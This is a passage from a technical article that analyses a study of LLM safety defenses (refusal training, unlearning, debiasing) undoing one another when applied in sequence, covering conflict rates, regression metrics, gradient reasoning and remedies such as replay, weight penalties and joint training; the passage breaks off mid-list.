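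According to the May version, DPO training makes one pass through PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human preferences about safe answers, at a low learning rate. CAT trains on harmful prompts from HarmBench. Meng and colleagues mostly kept the default settings from each method's published code. For TV, they subtracted the amount of the task vector that brought the stereotype score closest to 50 without damaging the model's general usefulness.

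The experiment applies the second defense with its usual training recipe, whichever defense came first. The recipe includes nothing meant to preserve the first defense's effect, so the experiment represents a provider that fixes one problem without considering the others.

The training and test prompts for harmful answers come from different collections, but those for stereotyping both come from StereoSet. A debiasing method may therefore partly learn StereoSet's style of sentence. If so, later training could disturb the improvement more easily.

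### How often conflicts occur

In the revision, 57 of the 144 pairs (about 40 percent) are defense conflicts. The rate depends heavily on which risk the first defense targets. Conflicts occur in 30 of the 48 pairs that start with debiasing, compared with 18 of 48 for safety training and 9 of 48 for unlearning.

Many of these regressions are small. In a recount of the published values, 31 of the 57 conflicts have a Relative Regression Rate (RRR) above 0.1. In the other 26, the later defense reversed at most a tenth of the earlier gain, and some of those could be noise. If a second defense had no real effect on the first risk, random variation in the score would still make the RRR positive about half the time, which is more often than Meng and colleagues observed. The total of 57 is therefore weak evidence that defenses tend to damage one another. The large regressions are better evidence,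 especially where the same pair produces them on several models.

The clearest pattern is that applying CAT after debiasing increases the stereotyping risk. This combination accounts for 12 of the 31 larger regressions, which is every case tested (two debiasing methods on each of six models). If the risk were equally likely to rise or fall in each case, the chance of 12 rises would be 1 in 4,096, though the real odds are less extreme because the models and methods are related. Of the remaining 132 pairs, 19 (about 14 percent) have an RRR above 0.1.

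CAT may be disruptive partly because it is strong. In the May data, CAT alone lowered the average rate of harmful answers across the six models from 65 percent to 21 percent, while DPO lowered it only to 45 percent. A defense that changes a model's behavior this much has more opportunity to disturb something else. Researchers could test whether CAT is unusually harmful to debiasing by stopping its training once it achieved the same reduction as DPO, then comparing the damage. A company that chose DPO to protect its debiasing would get much weaker protection against dangerous requests.

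Small models account for 34 of the 57 conflicts. Conflicts occurred in 47 percent of their pairs, compared with 32 percent for large models. Size may not be the reason, because Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B belong to different generations, as do Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 7B, so their original training differs as well. In the May version, the large models had more conflicts than the small ones when debiasing came first. All six models are far smaller than leading commercial models, and a modest trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters is a poor basis for guessing how those models would behave.

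### One pair in detail

CAT followed by TV on Qwen2.5-7B is one of the larger conflicts in the revision. The original model gave harmful answers to 0.6807 of the test prompts. CAT lowered this to 0.0058, and TV raised it to 0.2871. The regression rate is

RRR = (0.2871 − 0.0058) / (0.6807 − 0.0058) = 0.2813 / 0.6749 = 0.417

These fractions correspond to 825, 7 and 348 harmful answers out of 1,212. The debiasing step reversed about two fifths of CAT's improvement. The final model is still much safer than the original, but it gives roughly 50 times as many harmful answers as the model after CAT.

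In the May data, the same CAT-trained Qwen model gave harmful answers to 2.7 percent of prompts. Adding Unbias, NPO or RMU lowered this to between 1.2 and 1.7 percent, while adding TV raised it to 17.3 percent. So adding another defense did not generally weaken CAT's protection on this model.

After CAT, TV lowered the rate of harmful answers on both Llama models and both Gemma models, for example from 30.9 to 10.6 percent on Gemma 2 2B. An engineer who tested CAT and TV only on Llama and Gemma would have concluded that the two defenses work well together, then lost much of the protection when applying them to Qwen.

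The three risk scores also don't measure over-refusal. A model that gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of dangerous prompts may also refuse many harmless ones. If TV made the Qwen model more willing to answer in general, part of the regression could have come with an improvement in usefulness. The 348 harmful answers would still be unacceptable, but a company might try to fix them differently.

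### How the results changed between May and September

The summary counts from the two versions are close. The counts of pairs with an RRR above 0.1 come from recounting the published values.

| | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All conflicts | 56 | 57 |
| Debiasing first | 31 | 30 |
| Safety training first | 12 | 18 |
| Unlearning first | 13 | 9 |
| RRR above 0.1 | 32 | 31 |
| CAT after debiasing, RRR above 0.1 | 11 | 12 |
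| Conflicts on small models | 31 | 34 |

The individual results are much less stable. The May version reported two cases in which the final model had a higher risk than the undefended one, and called them catastrophic collapses.

One pair was DPO followed by RMU on Llama-3.2-1B. DPO lowered the share of harmful answers from 0.660 to 0.530, and RMU raised it to 0.663, for an RRR of 1.02. The final model was worse than the original by only 0.003, or about one prompt in 404, so "no better than the undefended model" would have been a fairer description. In the revision, DPO lowered the share from about 0.65 to 0.47, and RMU raised it to only 0.5248, for an RRR of 0.310. The two defenses still clearly conflicted, but most of DPO's benefit remained.

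The other collapse almost disappears in the revision. In the May version, Unbias lowered the stereotyping risk of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.270 to 0.011, and RMU then raised it to 0.299, for an RRR of 1.11. In the revision, the RRR for the same pair on the same model is 0.027. Random variation in the model's answers can't explain the difference, because the stereotype score doesn't use sampled answers. The same weights and scoring procedure should give the same result, so either the training or the scoring must have changed.

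Other changes suggest that the revision did more than correct a few table entries. The harmful-answer score of Qwen2.5-7B without any of the six defenses fell from 0.711 to 0.6807. The score after CAT fell from 0.027 to 0.0058, and the RRR for CAT followed by TV nearly doubled, from 0.21 to 0.417. Overall, the worst results became milder, while at least one moderate result became worse.

The revision also changed the definition of a defense conflict. The May version's main table applied that label to any RRR between 0 and 1, while the revision also requires the later defense to lower its own target risk. The May tables of raw scores covered only the first defense's target risk, so for most pairs readers couldn't check whether the second defense had worked. The revision's scores cover both risks, so readers can properly compare the two orders of a pair.

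The revision looks like a second run of the experiment by the same team under somewhat different conditions. Scores changed at every stage, starting with the undefended models, so nobody can tell from the two sets of results how much of the difference comes from training and how much from scoring. But some findings are reassuringly the same in both versions: debiasing is the easiest protection to disturb, CAT disturbs it most reliably, and small models have more conflicts.

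The comparison between safety training and unlearning is less secure. Their conflict rates were almost equal in the May version, but safety training has twice as many conflicts in the September version. A single RRR, such as the one for RMU after Unbias on one model, is weak evidence. This matters for the study's account of what happens inside the models, because the May version based much of it on the DPO and RMU pair on Llama-3.2-1B.

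### Whether the order matters

In May, Meng and colleagues argued that reversing the order of two defenses could turn a severe conflict into a strong synergy. One of their examples was DPO and RMU on Llama-3.2-1B. The RRR was 1.02 with DPO first and slightly below zero with RMU first, which they counted as a synergy.

These two numbers describe different risks, harmful answers in the first case and leaked text in the second. A company can learn almost nothing about the safety of the final model from the "synergy", which was a fall in extraction strength from 0.037 to 0.036.

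In the revision's final scores, however, the model refuses more often when DPO comes first, even though this is the supposedly conflicting order and it damages the refusals. The final harmful-answer score is 0.5248 with DPO first and 0.5553 with RMU first.

This happens because DPO improves a model less when RMU has already been applied. DPO alone brings the score to about 0.47. The final score is about 0.055 worse than that when RMU comes after DPO, and about 0.085 worse when RMU comes first. The RRR includes only the 0.055 loss, which occurs after DPO has made its gain. The 0.085 loss is left out because that part of the gain never appeared. It doesn't count as a conflict either, since DPO still reduces harmful answers, though by less than it would have without RMU.

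The two orders differ by 37 answers out of 1,212, and another training run might reverse the difference. This is too little evidence to recommend applying DPO first, but the two regression rates are not a good reason to recommend RMU first either.

For Unbias and CAT on Llama-3-8B, the final scores in the revision support the original advice. Applying CAT first gives a lower final risk of both stereotyping and harmful answers, so a company that cares only about those two risks has no reason to apply Unbias first. The May data may explain this result. Unbias lowered the model's stereotyping risk from 0.361 to 0.003, but CAT then raised it to 0.253. Adding Unbias to the CAT-trained model slightly improved its safety score, from 0.198 to 0.183. When one defense disrupts the other much more than the reverse, it makes sense to apply the disruptive one first.

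The May version also gives enough scores to compare both orders of Unbias and CAT on Gemma 2 2B, at least for harmful answers:

| Sequence | Original model | After first defense | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbias, then CAT | 0.559 | 0.661 | 0.319 |
| CAT, then Unbias | 0.559 | 0.309 | 0.220 |

Applying CAT first again gives the safer model. The table also shows that, as a side effect, Unbias raised the share of harmful answers by 0.102 on the original model but lowered it by 0.089 on the CAT-trained model. A test of Unbias alone, like those in CrossRiskEval, would have given the wrong direction for the CAT-trained model.

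The second defense's gain can mislead in this case too. Measured from M1, CAT's gain after Unbias is 0.342, compared with 0.250 when CAT is applied to the original model. CAT seems to work better after Unbias. But part of that larger gain consists of repairing the damage that Unbias had just done, and the final score of 0.319 is slightly worse than the 0.309 that CAT reaches alone. To judge whether an earlier defense has helped or hindered a later one, it is better to compare final scores:

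S2(D2(D1(M0))) − S2(D2(M0))

A positive result means the later defense leaves a higher risk than it would have alone. This comparison needs no extra training runs because ConflictEval's M1 checkpoints already cover each defense alone.

### What the regression rate can hide

The first defense's gain varies enormously from pair to pair, which distorts comparisons of the regression rate. Four pairs from the May version show how:

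| Model and pair | First defense's target | Original model | After first | After both | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Unbias then CAT | Stereotyping | 0.361 | 0.003 | 0.253 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Unbias then DPO | Stereotyping | 0.149 | 0.030 | 0.115 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 2B, NPO then CAT | Leaked text | 0.983 | 0.031 | 0.068 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO then TV | Harmful answers | 0.711 | 0.555 | 0.203 | −2.26 |

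The first two rates are nearly equal, but risk rose almost three times as much on Llama as on Gemma. Gemma started with less measured bias, so the same fraction represents a smaller change.

In the third row, the leakage score more than doubles after CAT, yet the RRR is only 0.04 because the original model leaked so much memorized text and NPO had removed so much of it. Whether this is a serious regression depends on the text. A score of 0.068 is low, but a provider might care about any increase if the text includes home addresses or medical records.

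The last row is the most extreme synergy in the May version. TV lowered harmful answers by 0.352, a large improvement, but the rate of −2.26 makes it look even larger because DPO had lowered them by only 0.156. Averaging such values across pairs could let one large synergy cancel several conflicts, even though it would not help customers of the conflicted models.

A score can also reach a floor. In the May data, NPO brought the leakage score of both Gemma models and both Qwen models to 0.030 or 0.031. Adding Unbias, TV or DPO afterward left it at 0.030 or 0.031 in all 12 cases. This uniformity suggests that the score had little room to fall further, perhaps because even unrelated sentences share a few common words. Once the score is at the floor, a later defense could make the model more likely to recite the memorized text without changing the score, as long as the model didn't begin to recite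 it.

This offers a partial explanation for a result that surprised Meng and colleagues. Earlier research had shown that ordinary fine-tuning can bring back unlearned content, but in their experiments unlearning mostly survived later defenses. They suggested that training against a specific risk may revive memorized content less than general training does, which is plausible. The large first gains may also have made the regression rates small, and the floor may have hidden some changes. A test with reworded questions might find less resilience than their leakage test did.

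In the May version, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a leakage score of only 0.19 before unlearning, versus 0.98 for Gemma 2 2B. It had learned the invented authors poorly, so there was less private text to protect and less for a later defense to bring back. Its results therefore add little to the evidence on privacy, though they have the same weight in the totals as any others.

### Why debiasing may look especially fragile

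The way fairness is scored could raise the number of conflicts when debiasing comes first. The stereotyping risk is lowest when the stereotype score is exactly 50, and it rises on both sides. For harmful answers and leaked text, however, a change in the right direction always lowers the risk score until it reaches its minimum.

In the May version, Unbias reduced Llama-3-8B's risk to 0.0034, which put its stereotype score within 0.17 points of the ideal. Almost any further change in the score, toward stereotypes or away from them, would raise the measured risk, so a second defense that only perturbed the model at random would nearly always produce a conflict.

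In the May data, later defenses raised the stereotyping risk in 19 of 24 cases after debiasing with Unbias, but in only 12 of 24 after debiasing with TV. Meng and colleagues suggested that TV's direct edits to the weights might be more stable. The difference may also be partly due to TV having done less debiasing. Its average remaining risk across the six models was 0.102, compared with 0.041 for Unbias, so its scores were further from 50 on average and random changes were more likely to bring them closer.

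Meng and colleagues chose the strength of TV that gave the best stereotype score. This may add to the problem, because a setting chosen for its test score will tend to look slightly worse after any change. Researchers could reduce this effect by choosing the strength on one set of sentences and measuring the regression on another.

These objections apply mainly to small regressions. They can't explain why CAT moved Llama-3-8B from 0.003 back up to 0.253, a shift of about 12 points in the stereotype score. But because of them, a raw count of fairness conflicts probably exaggerates the difference between debiasing and the other defenses. Publishing the stereotype score itself, with its direction, would show whether the later defense restored the old stereotypes or pushed the model too far the other way.

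### How an older study handled repeated runs

Meng and colleagues trained each pair once, and no other team seems to have replicated their experiment since May 2026. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, tested pairs of defenses more carefully, but on much smaller models. They used image classifiers trained to recognize handwritten digits, clothing, and animals or vehicles.

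They combined methods for proving ownership of a model or dataset with either differentially private training or adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist slightly altered images. They had reason to expect these defenses to conflict. A backdoor watermark, for instance, makes a model memorize a set of unusual images with chosen labels, and differential privacy discourages such memorization by limiting the influence of any single example.

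Szyller and Asokan trained each single defense five times and each pair ten times, more than 1,000 models in total. They called a pair a conflict only if overall accuracy or resistance to altered images fell by more than 10 percentage points, or if the watermark's accuracy fell by more than 30.

They then used a t-test to check whether the combined model's score differed from that of a model with one defense. If it did, they used an equivalence test to check whether the difference was within the limit. On the clothing images, combining differentially private training with ownership checks produced a detectable change in overall accuracy, but the change was within the limit, so they treated the accuracy as preserved. But the watermark's own accuracy dropped sharply on all three sets of images.

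ConflictEval has no such margin, since any RRR above zero can count as a conflict. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the DPO and RMU example would no longer be a conflict in either order, because DPO loses about 5.5 points when RMU comes afterward and about 8.5 when RMU comes first. That limit may be too generous for harmful answers. A provider could reasonably refuse to accept an extra 5 harmful answers per 100 dangerous prompts, but it would have to state its limit before seeing the results, based on how much harm it considers tolerable.

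Running all 144 pairs ten times would take a lot of compute with language models. Running only a few important pairs ten times would take much less and would answer the most pressing questions. CAT after Unbias is an obvious candidate because the effect was large in both versions. RMU after Unbias on Qwen2.5-1.5B is another because its results differed between the May and September versions. If ten runs with fixed settings gave regression rates scattered between 0.03 and 1.11, chance in training could explain that difference. If all ten rates were near 0.03, a change in settings or scoring would be the likelier cause.

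### Whether the goals conflict or only the methods

ConflictEval tests one defense applied after another but does not compare this with joint training. Suppose unlearning after DPO raises harmful answers from 0.47 to 0.52. If joint training on both goals could reach 0.47 with equally little leakage, the increase would come from training in separate steps. If joint training also ended at 0.52, the two goals might conflict in a model of that size, and changing the order would be unlikely to fix the problem.

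Research on older models gives reasons to expect both outcomes. Szyller and Asokan looked for settings that would let conflicting defenses coexist and found no satisfactory balance. They then redesigned the ownership checks to depend less on the features that the other protections disturbed. This removed the conflict with differentially private training but did not affect the one with adversarial training.

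Duddu and colleagues found a similar variety in their survey. One earlier study found that a model generalized less well when adversarial training was combined with differential privacy. Other researchers rewrote the adversarial training objective to include both protections and kept the privacy guarantee. Adversarial training can also suppress backdoor watermarks, but a watermark can survive if its images are altered more strongly than those the training covered. Each comparison involved the same goals but different methods.

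The unlearning results in ConflictEval fit this view, though less securely. In the May version, applying RMU after Unbias raised the stereotyping risk on five of the six models, while applying NPO raised it on two. Both methods were meant to remove the same text, and NPO did less damage, so the RMU results don't show that protecting privacy itself undermines fairness. The ranking of the two methods is also uncertain, because one of those RMU results changed considerably in the revision.

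Meng and colleagues argued in May that conflicts come from specific incompatibilities between defenses and not from further training in general, because the damage varied so much from one pair to another. But the defenses also vary in how much they change the model, so a weak second defense might leave the first one intact because it does very little. A control that trains on harmless text in the second step would help separate these explanations. Running this control for each of the six first defenses, and joint training for a selection of pairs, would take about a dozen extra runs per model, compared with the 30 that ConflictEval already uses.

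## Why a later defense can undo an earlier one, and how to prevent it

A second round of training changes weights that the first defense depends on, and calculus shows when this does damage. The same calculus applies to any two rounds of training, whatever their goals, so it can't explain why only some pairs of defenses conflict. Researchers have looked inside the models to find the reason.

### What an update does to an earlier loss

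Let θ1 be the list of all the model's weights after the first defense, and L1 the loss that this defense trained the model to reduce. The second defense changes the weights by d, a list with one number per weight. If the changes are small, the first loss changes by about

L1(θ1 + d) − L1(θ1) ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The gradient, g, lists the slope of L1 for each weight. The product g·d multiplies each slope by the change in that weight and adds up the results. The Hessian, H, is a table of curvatures, which measure how each slope changes as each weight changes. In the last term, dᵀ is d written as a row, so the multiplication gives a single number.

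If the first defense trained until L1 reached a minimum, every slope is zero, so g·d is zero too. Only the curvature term remains, and at a minimum it can't be negative. A small step by the second defense therefore leaves L1 unchanged if the direction is flat and raises it if the direction is curved.

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and L1 = 2x², which is lowest at x = 0. Changing y has no effect on L1. Moving x from 0 to 0.1 raises L1 by 0.02, and moving it from 0 to 0.2 raises L1 by 0.08, so doubling the step quadruples the damage. This is a problem for a provider that makes many small patches. If two patches each move x by 0.1 in the same direction, the first raises L1 by 0.02 and the second by 0.06, although either alone would raise it by only 0.02.

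Few defenses train to an exact minimum. The DPO loss for a pair of answers keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so it never reaches a minimum. DPO in ConflictEval also made only one pass through its data. L1 therefore still has some slope after training, and a later update that happens to move the weights down that slope will lower L1. This may partly explain the synergies in ConflictEval, where the later defense also reduced the earlier defense's target risk.

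The formula describes a training loss, and the share of harmful answers may not change in proportion to that loss. A model's preference for refusing may weaken considerably before any refusal turns into a harmful answer, and then a little more weakening may turn many refusals into harmful answers at once.

### Why the two orders end in different places

Let θ0 be the weights before either defense, g1 and g2 the gradients of the two losses at that point, and H1 and H2 their curvatures. The learning rates η1 and η2 set the size of each training step. One step on L1 changes the weights by −η1g1. This also changes the slope of L2, from g2 to about g2 − η1H2g1. A step on L2 from the new position takes the weights to

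θ0 − η1g1 − η2g2 + η1η2H2g1

In the opposite order, they end at

θ0 − η1g1 − η2g2 + η1η2H1g2

Subtracting the second result from the first leaves

η1η2(H2g1 − H1g2)

The orders therefore differ because each defense changes the slope that the other one follows. If neither did, the order wouldn't matter.

A model with a single weight, w, illustrates this. Let L1 = ½w², which is lowest at 0, and L2 = ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Both learning rates are 0.5 and w starts at 0. With L1 first, w stays at 0 because L1 is already at its minimum, and the step on L2 then moves it to 0.5. With L2 first, w moves to 0.5 and the step on L1 moves it back to 0.25. The two results differ by 0.25, as the formula predicts, and each order leaves w closer to the minimum of the loss applied last than the other order does.

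With enough training steps, the last loss in this example would completely determine the result. But a language model has billions of weights and can often satisfy both goals, so the last defense needn't erase the first. A difference in weights also affects a risk score only if those weights influence that risk, so applying the defenses in two different orders can produce quite different models with almost the same share of harmful answers.

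### Guarantees that add up

Differential privacy is a useful contrast, because its protection survives composition in a predictable way. A training procedure A is differentially private with budget ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) is in S]

(The version that most engineers use adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side.) If the man who asked for deletion appears in one training record, that record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. Now suppose the company trains the resulting model again on the same data, with another private procedure and another budget of 0.5. The factors multiply to about 2.72, which is e¹, so the budgets add:

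ε(total) = ε1 + ε2

The sum is valid because the second procedure's bound holds for every starting model, including whichever one the first procedure produced. A benchmark score applies only to the model that was tested, so a low extraction strength measured on M1 after unlearning doesn't limit how much M2 will leak.

Later steps that don't use the private records again don't weaken the differential privacy guarantee. This is the post-processing property, and it is why Duddu and colleagues call defenses applied after differentially private training "free." Debiasing the model with sentences from StereoSet would qualify, but unlearning the man's details with NPO would mean training on his record again, so the company would have to make that step private too or give up the guarantee.

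The guarantee also covers nothing but privacy. A comparable one for refusals would have to limit how much a defense D2 can raise the share of harmful answers in any starting model M:

S1(D2(M)) ≤ S1(M) + τ, for every M

Ten patches with this property would raise the risk by at most 10τ, and the provider would know this in advance. None of the six methods in ConflictEval has such a bound, so the provider has to test each new checkpoint.

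### Where two defenses meet inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In the May version of *Defenses at Odds*, Meng and colleagues looked for the layers that each defense relies on in three sequences of defenses: DPO then RMU on Llama-3.2-1B, the same two in the opposite order, and Unbias then CAT on Gemma 2 2B.

They began with the model's internal representations of 100 harmless and 100 risky queries. In each layer, they measured the angle between a harmless and a risky query, subtracted the typical angle between two harmless ones, and compared the results before and after the defense. They treated layers where the defense had pushed the two kinds of query further apart as candidates.

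They then tested the candidates by activation patching. For each query, they ran the defended model but replaced one layer's activations with those from the same layer before the defense. They counted a layer as critical if patching it changed the risk score clearly more than patching other layers did. On Llama, the critical layers were 6 to 8 for DPO and 4 to 7 for the RMU step that followed, so the two defenses shared layers 6 and 7.

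Sharing layers doesn't by itself explain the conflict. In the opposite order, which the May version treated as harmless, the defenses also shared two layers, 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so a random set of three and a random set of four would share at least one layer about 61 percent of the time.

The better candidate for an explanation is direction. Let τ1 be the change in weights that the first defense made and τ2 the change that the second made afterward. Meng and colleagues define a parameter conflict score as

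PCS = (τ2·τ1) / ‖τ1‖

where ‖τ1‖ is the length of τ1. A negative score means that the second defense moved the weights partly back the way they had come. In the shared layers, the score was −0.69 for DPO then RMU and −0.09 for the opposite order.

The formula for the first of these numbers, the PCS, doesn't divide by the length of τ2, so it isn't a cosine similarity, although the paper's introduction calls it one. For example, if τ1 = (3, 4) and τ2 = (−2, 1), the PCS is −0.4 and the cosine is −0.18. Doubling the second update, τ2, would double the PCS to −0.8 but leave the cosine unchanged. A PCS near zero may therefore mean that the second update was at right angles to the first, as Meng and colleagues interpret it, or just that it was small.

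### How far opposing updates explain regressions

Across all 144 pairs in the May version, the PCS of the whole model had a rank correlation of −0.511 with the Relative Regression Rate, so pairs with more strongly opposed updates tended to have larger regressions. This moderate correlation accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The size of the second update could explain part of it, because a larger update can both have a more negative PCS and do more damage. The reported significance (p < 0.001) is also hard to interpret if the test treated the pairs as independent, since they share six models and six defenses.

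The September revision has a more striking result from 11 selected cases. The second defense's update opposed the shift the first defense had produced in all eight cases with a regression and in none of the three without one. If the cases were independent and drawn at random, and opposition were unrelated to regression, a split this clean would occur about once in 165 draws. But the cases weren't drawn at random, so the pattern may be weaker in the other 133.

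The opposing shift may also reflect the regression rather than cause it. If unlearning makes a model answer dangerous prompts again, its internal activity on those prompts should come to resemble the undefended model's, because its behavior does. To show that the shift causes the regression, researchers would have to block the opposing part of the update in one copy of the model, block an equally large but unrelated part in another, and find that only the first copy kept its refusals.

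The explanation of why order matters is even weaker. Meng and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model with each defense, found the main direction in which each defense shifted a layer's activity, and took the cosine between the two directions. For DPO and RMU on Llama-3.2-1B, this layer-wise conflict score fell from +0.25 in layer 3 to −0.03 in layer 6 and −0.10 in layer 7. The score is the same for both orders by construction, so it can explain a difference between them only through which layers the defenses share, and here that depends on whether layer 7 passed the test for a critical layer. The difference is also smaller in the revision, where the final scores for harmful answers were fairly close in the two orders.

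The negative scores are also small. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the width of this model, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so −0.03 is barely distinguishable from no relationship. Meng and colleagues found each direction with principal component analysis, which identifies a line but not which way it points. The sign of the cosine is meaningful only if the researchers orient both lines, for example toward the average shift, and the definition of the score doesn't include this step.

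### Neurons that serve two risks

Meng, Cong and colleagues looked for conflicts at a finer scale, in single neurons. In CrossRiskEval, a neuron is one number in the middle of a layer's feed-forward network, the part that transforms each word's representation separately. To find out whether a neuron contributes to a risky answer, they raised its activity from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. At each step they measured the slope of P, the probability of the risky answer, and then calculated

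attribution = normal activity × average slope of P

A positive value means that the neuron makes the risky answer more likely. For each risk, the neurons with the largest absolute values were kept, usually between 0.05 and 0.15 percent of the total. A neuron is "conflict-entangled" if it was kept for two risks and its values for them have opposite signs, so that turning it up increases one risk and reduces the other.

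In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, about 458 neurons were on the list for fairness. Of the conflict-entangled neurons, 26 linked fairness with privacy and 19 linked fairness with safety. Two unrelated lists of this length would share about one neuron at most, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. But the overlap may not be specific to risk, because some neurons could strongly influence almost any answer and so appear on every list. Running the same attribution on harmless questions and answers would show how many do.

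Meng, Cong and colleagues then tested whether a defense shifts these neurons in the direction its side effects suggest. For each risk, they measured the share of conflict-entangled neurons whose activity had changed in a way that increases that risk. For four of the five safety defenses, the direction of the neurons' changes matched the measured changes in privacy and fairness. If each defense had a 50 percent chance of matching, at least four of the five would match 19 percent of the time, so these results are weak evidence on their own. However, most of the privacy and fairness defenses also matched.

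Meng, Cong and colleagues found that setting the selected neurons to zero made risky answers less likely. This shows that the neurons affect the risks, but not that changes in them cause a defense's side effects. The obvious test would be to train a defense while holding these neurons fixed. They propose something similar as a remedy, fine-tuning that avoids the neurons most important to other risks, but they didn't try it.

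### Freezing a layer

Meng and colleagues did try a remedy based on their layer analysis. They chose a layer with a high conflict between the two defenses, then trained the second defense as usual while leaving that layer's weights unchanged. The May version reports three cases:

| Model and pair | Frozen layer | Original risk | After first defense | After both | After both, with freezing | RRR without and with freezing |
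|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO then RMU | 7 | 0.660 | 0.530 | 0.663 | 0.510 | 1.02, −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Unbias then CAT | 9 | 0.149 | 0.030 | 0.081 | 0.066 | 0.43, 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Unbias then RMU | 6 | 0.270 | 0.011 | 0.299 | 0.054 | 1.11, 0.16 |

The risk is harmful answers in the Llama case and stereotyping in the other two. Freezing seems to have removed the regression on Llama and most of it on Qwen, but less than a third of it on Gemma. The second defense also did slightly better at its own task with freezing in all three cases. On Gemma, for example, harmful answers fell to 29.8 percent with freezing and 31.9 percent without it.

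These results are less convincing because the two largest regressions without freezing shrank in the September revision. On Qwen, the RRR with no frozen layer was then lower than the 0.16 that freezing had achieved in May, so whatever changed between the two versions had about as large an effect as freezing. The second defense's improvement is also a little suspicious, since an optimizer with fewer weights to adjust would normally do the same or worse. A fair test would train each pair with no layer frozen, with the chosen layer frozen, and with a random layer frozen, repeating each several times. The random layer is needed for comparison because freezing any layer makes the update smaller.

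Freezing a layer's weights also doesn't freeze its activity. Layer 7 takes its input from earlier layers, which RMU could still change. To use the method, a provider must also train a separate model with only the second defense to compute the conflict scores, which roughly doubles the training needed for the patch.

### Penalizing opposing shifts

The September revision tests a softer constraint, a penalty called CTDR. It leaves the layers trainable but adds a cost to the second defense's loss when the new shift opposes the earlier one. A simple penalty of this kind would be

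λ × max(0, −s1·s2)

where s1 is the shift in the model's activity from the first defense, s2 is the shift from the second, and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero unless the shifts oppose each other, so the second defense remains free to move in any other direction.

With the penalty, the later defense kept about 97 percent or more of its gain in the six cases that Meng and colleagues tested. If unlearning alone had lowered extraction strength by 0.60, for instance, unlearning with the penalty would still lower it by about 0.58 or more. These were selected cases with one training run per pair, so the result may not hold more widely.

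CTDR also tests the explanation more directly than a correlation does, because it acts on the supposed cause. But any penalty that shrinks the second update should reduce the damage somewhat, as the curvature formula shows. Comparing CTDR with an equally strong penalty on unrelated shifts would show how much the direction matters.

### Methods from continual learning

A neural network trained on one task after another can lose old skills as it learns new ones, a long-standing problem called catastrophic forgetting. Research on continual learning offers three main remedies, all of which can be applied to safety defenses.

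Replay mixes examples from the earlier training into the later run. For the company in the deletion example, this means training on

L2 + λL1

where L2 is the unlearning loss and L1 is now the refusal loss on a stored sample of the old refusal data. If the refusal training had reached a minimum, the added term has no slope at first and doesn't affect the first step. It starts to push back once the weights have moved by d, when its slope is about Hd. Replay therefore permits some damage and then holds it in check, and a larger λ stops it sooner. Like a retain term, it protects only what the stored sample covers, and if the *earlier* defense was an unlearning step, it requires the text that the company promised to delete.

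A weight-change penalty avoids this last problem, because it needs no old data during the later run. *Elastic weight consolidation*, a well-known method from 2017, adds

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢdᵢ²

to the new loss, where dᵢ is the change in weight i and Fᵢ estimates how sharply the old loss curves along that weight. The company would calculate F right after the unlearning, while it still had the man's details, then delete them and keep F. (F comes from his data, so the company should treat it as sensitive too.)

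The penalty approximates ½ dᵀHd but ignores interactions between weights. Suppose the old loss is (x + y)², with a minimum at x = y = 0. Raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.04, but the penalty with λ = 1 is only 0.02. Raising x by 0.1 and lowering y by 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, but the penalty is still 0.02. With billions of weights, such errors could leave a refusal mechanism underprotected while blocking safe changes.

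Projection removes the harmful part of an update and keeps the rest. If u is a direction to protect, the engineers replace each update d with

d − [(d·u)/(u·u)] u

In the earlier example, where τ1 = (3, 4) and τ2 = (−2, 1), protecting the direction of τ1 changes the second update to (−1.76, 1.32), which has a PCS of exactly zero. But a PCS of zero doesn't guarantee that the first defense survives, because that defense's loss may also curve in directions other than τ1. Choosing which directions to protect is the hard part. Protecting more of them makes the old defense safer but leaves fewer for the new one to use, and after many patches there may be few left.

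### Training for both goals at once

Joint training settles where the slopes of the losses cancel, g1 + g2 = 0, rather than where the last loss alone would take the model. In the one-weight example, w ends at 0.5, halfway between the two targets, whatever order the engineers list them in. If the model can fully satisfy both goals, joint training can find weights where both slopes are zero. Otherwise, it reaches a compromise that depends on how heavily each loss is weighted.

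Duddu and colleagues surveyed research on older models, which includes cases where a compromise is unavoidable. Adversarial training moves a classifier's decision boundary away from the training examples, while training for fairness between groups can move it closer. Several teams reduced this conflict by giving more weight to minority groups in the adversarial loss. Theoretical work has shown that no binary classifier can fully achieve both differential privacy and fairness while remaining highly useful, so researchers look for acceptable trade-offs.

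Duddu and colleagues found that joint objectives usually involve a trade-off between the two defenses' effectiveness, or between effectiveness and usefulness, and that researchers had struggled to extend them beyond two defenses. Each objective also suits a particular pair of methods, so adding a new defense requires designing and tuning a new objective.

### Predicting conflicts before training

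All of these remedies take effort, so it would help to know in advance which pairs need them. The rule from Duddu and colleagues that did much better than guessing on classifiers is a procedure for this, called Def\Con. It assigns each defense to a stage (before, during or after training) and then asks up to three more questions about the pair:

1. Do both defenses act in the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
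2. Does the later defense make a global change, meaning one that alters the model or transforms all the training data? If so, predict a conflict. If it changes only some records or outputs, or nothing, predict none.
3. Does the earlier defense rely on something that is normally a risk, as a watermark may rely on a backdoor? If not, predict no conflict. If so, go to question 4.
4. Does the later defense protect against that risk, even unintentionally? If so, predict a conflict.

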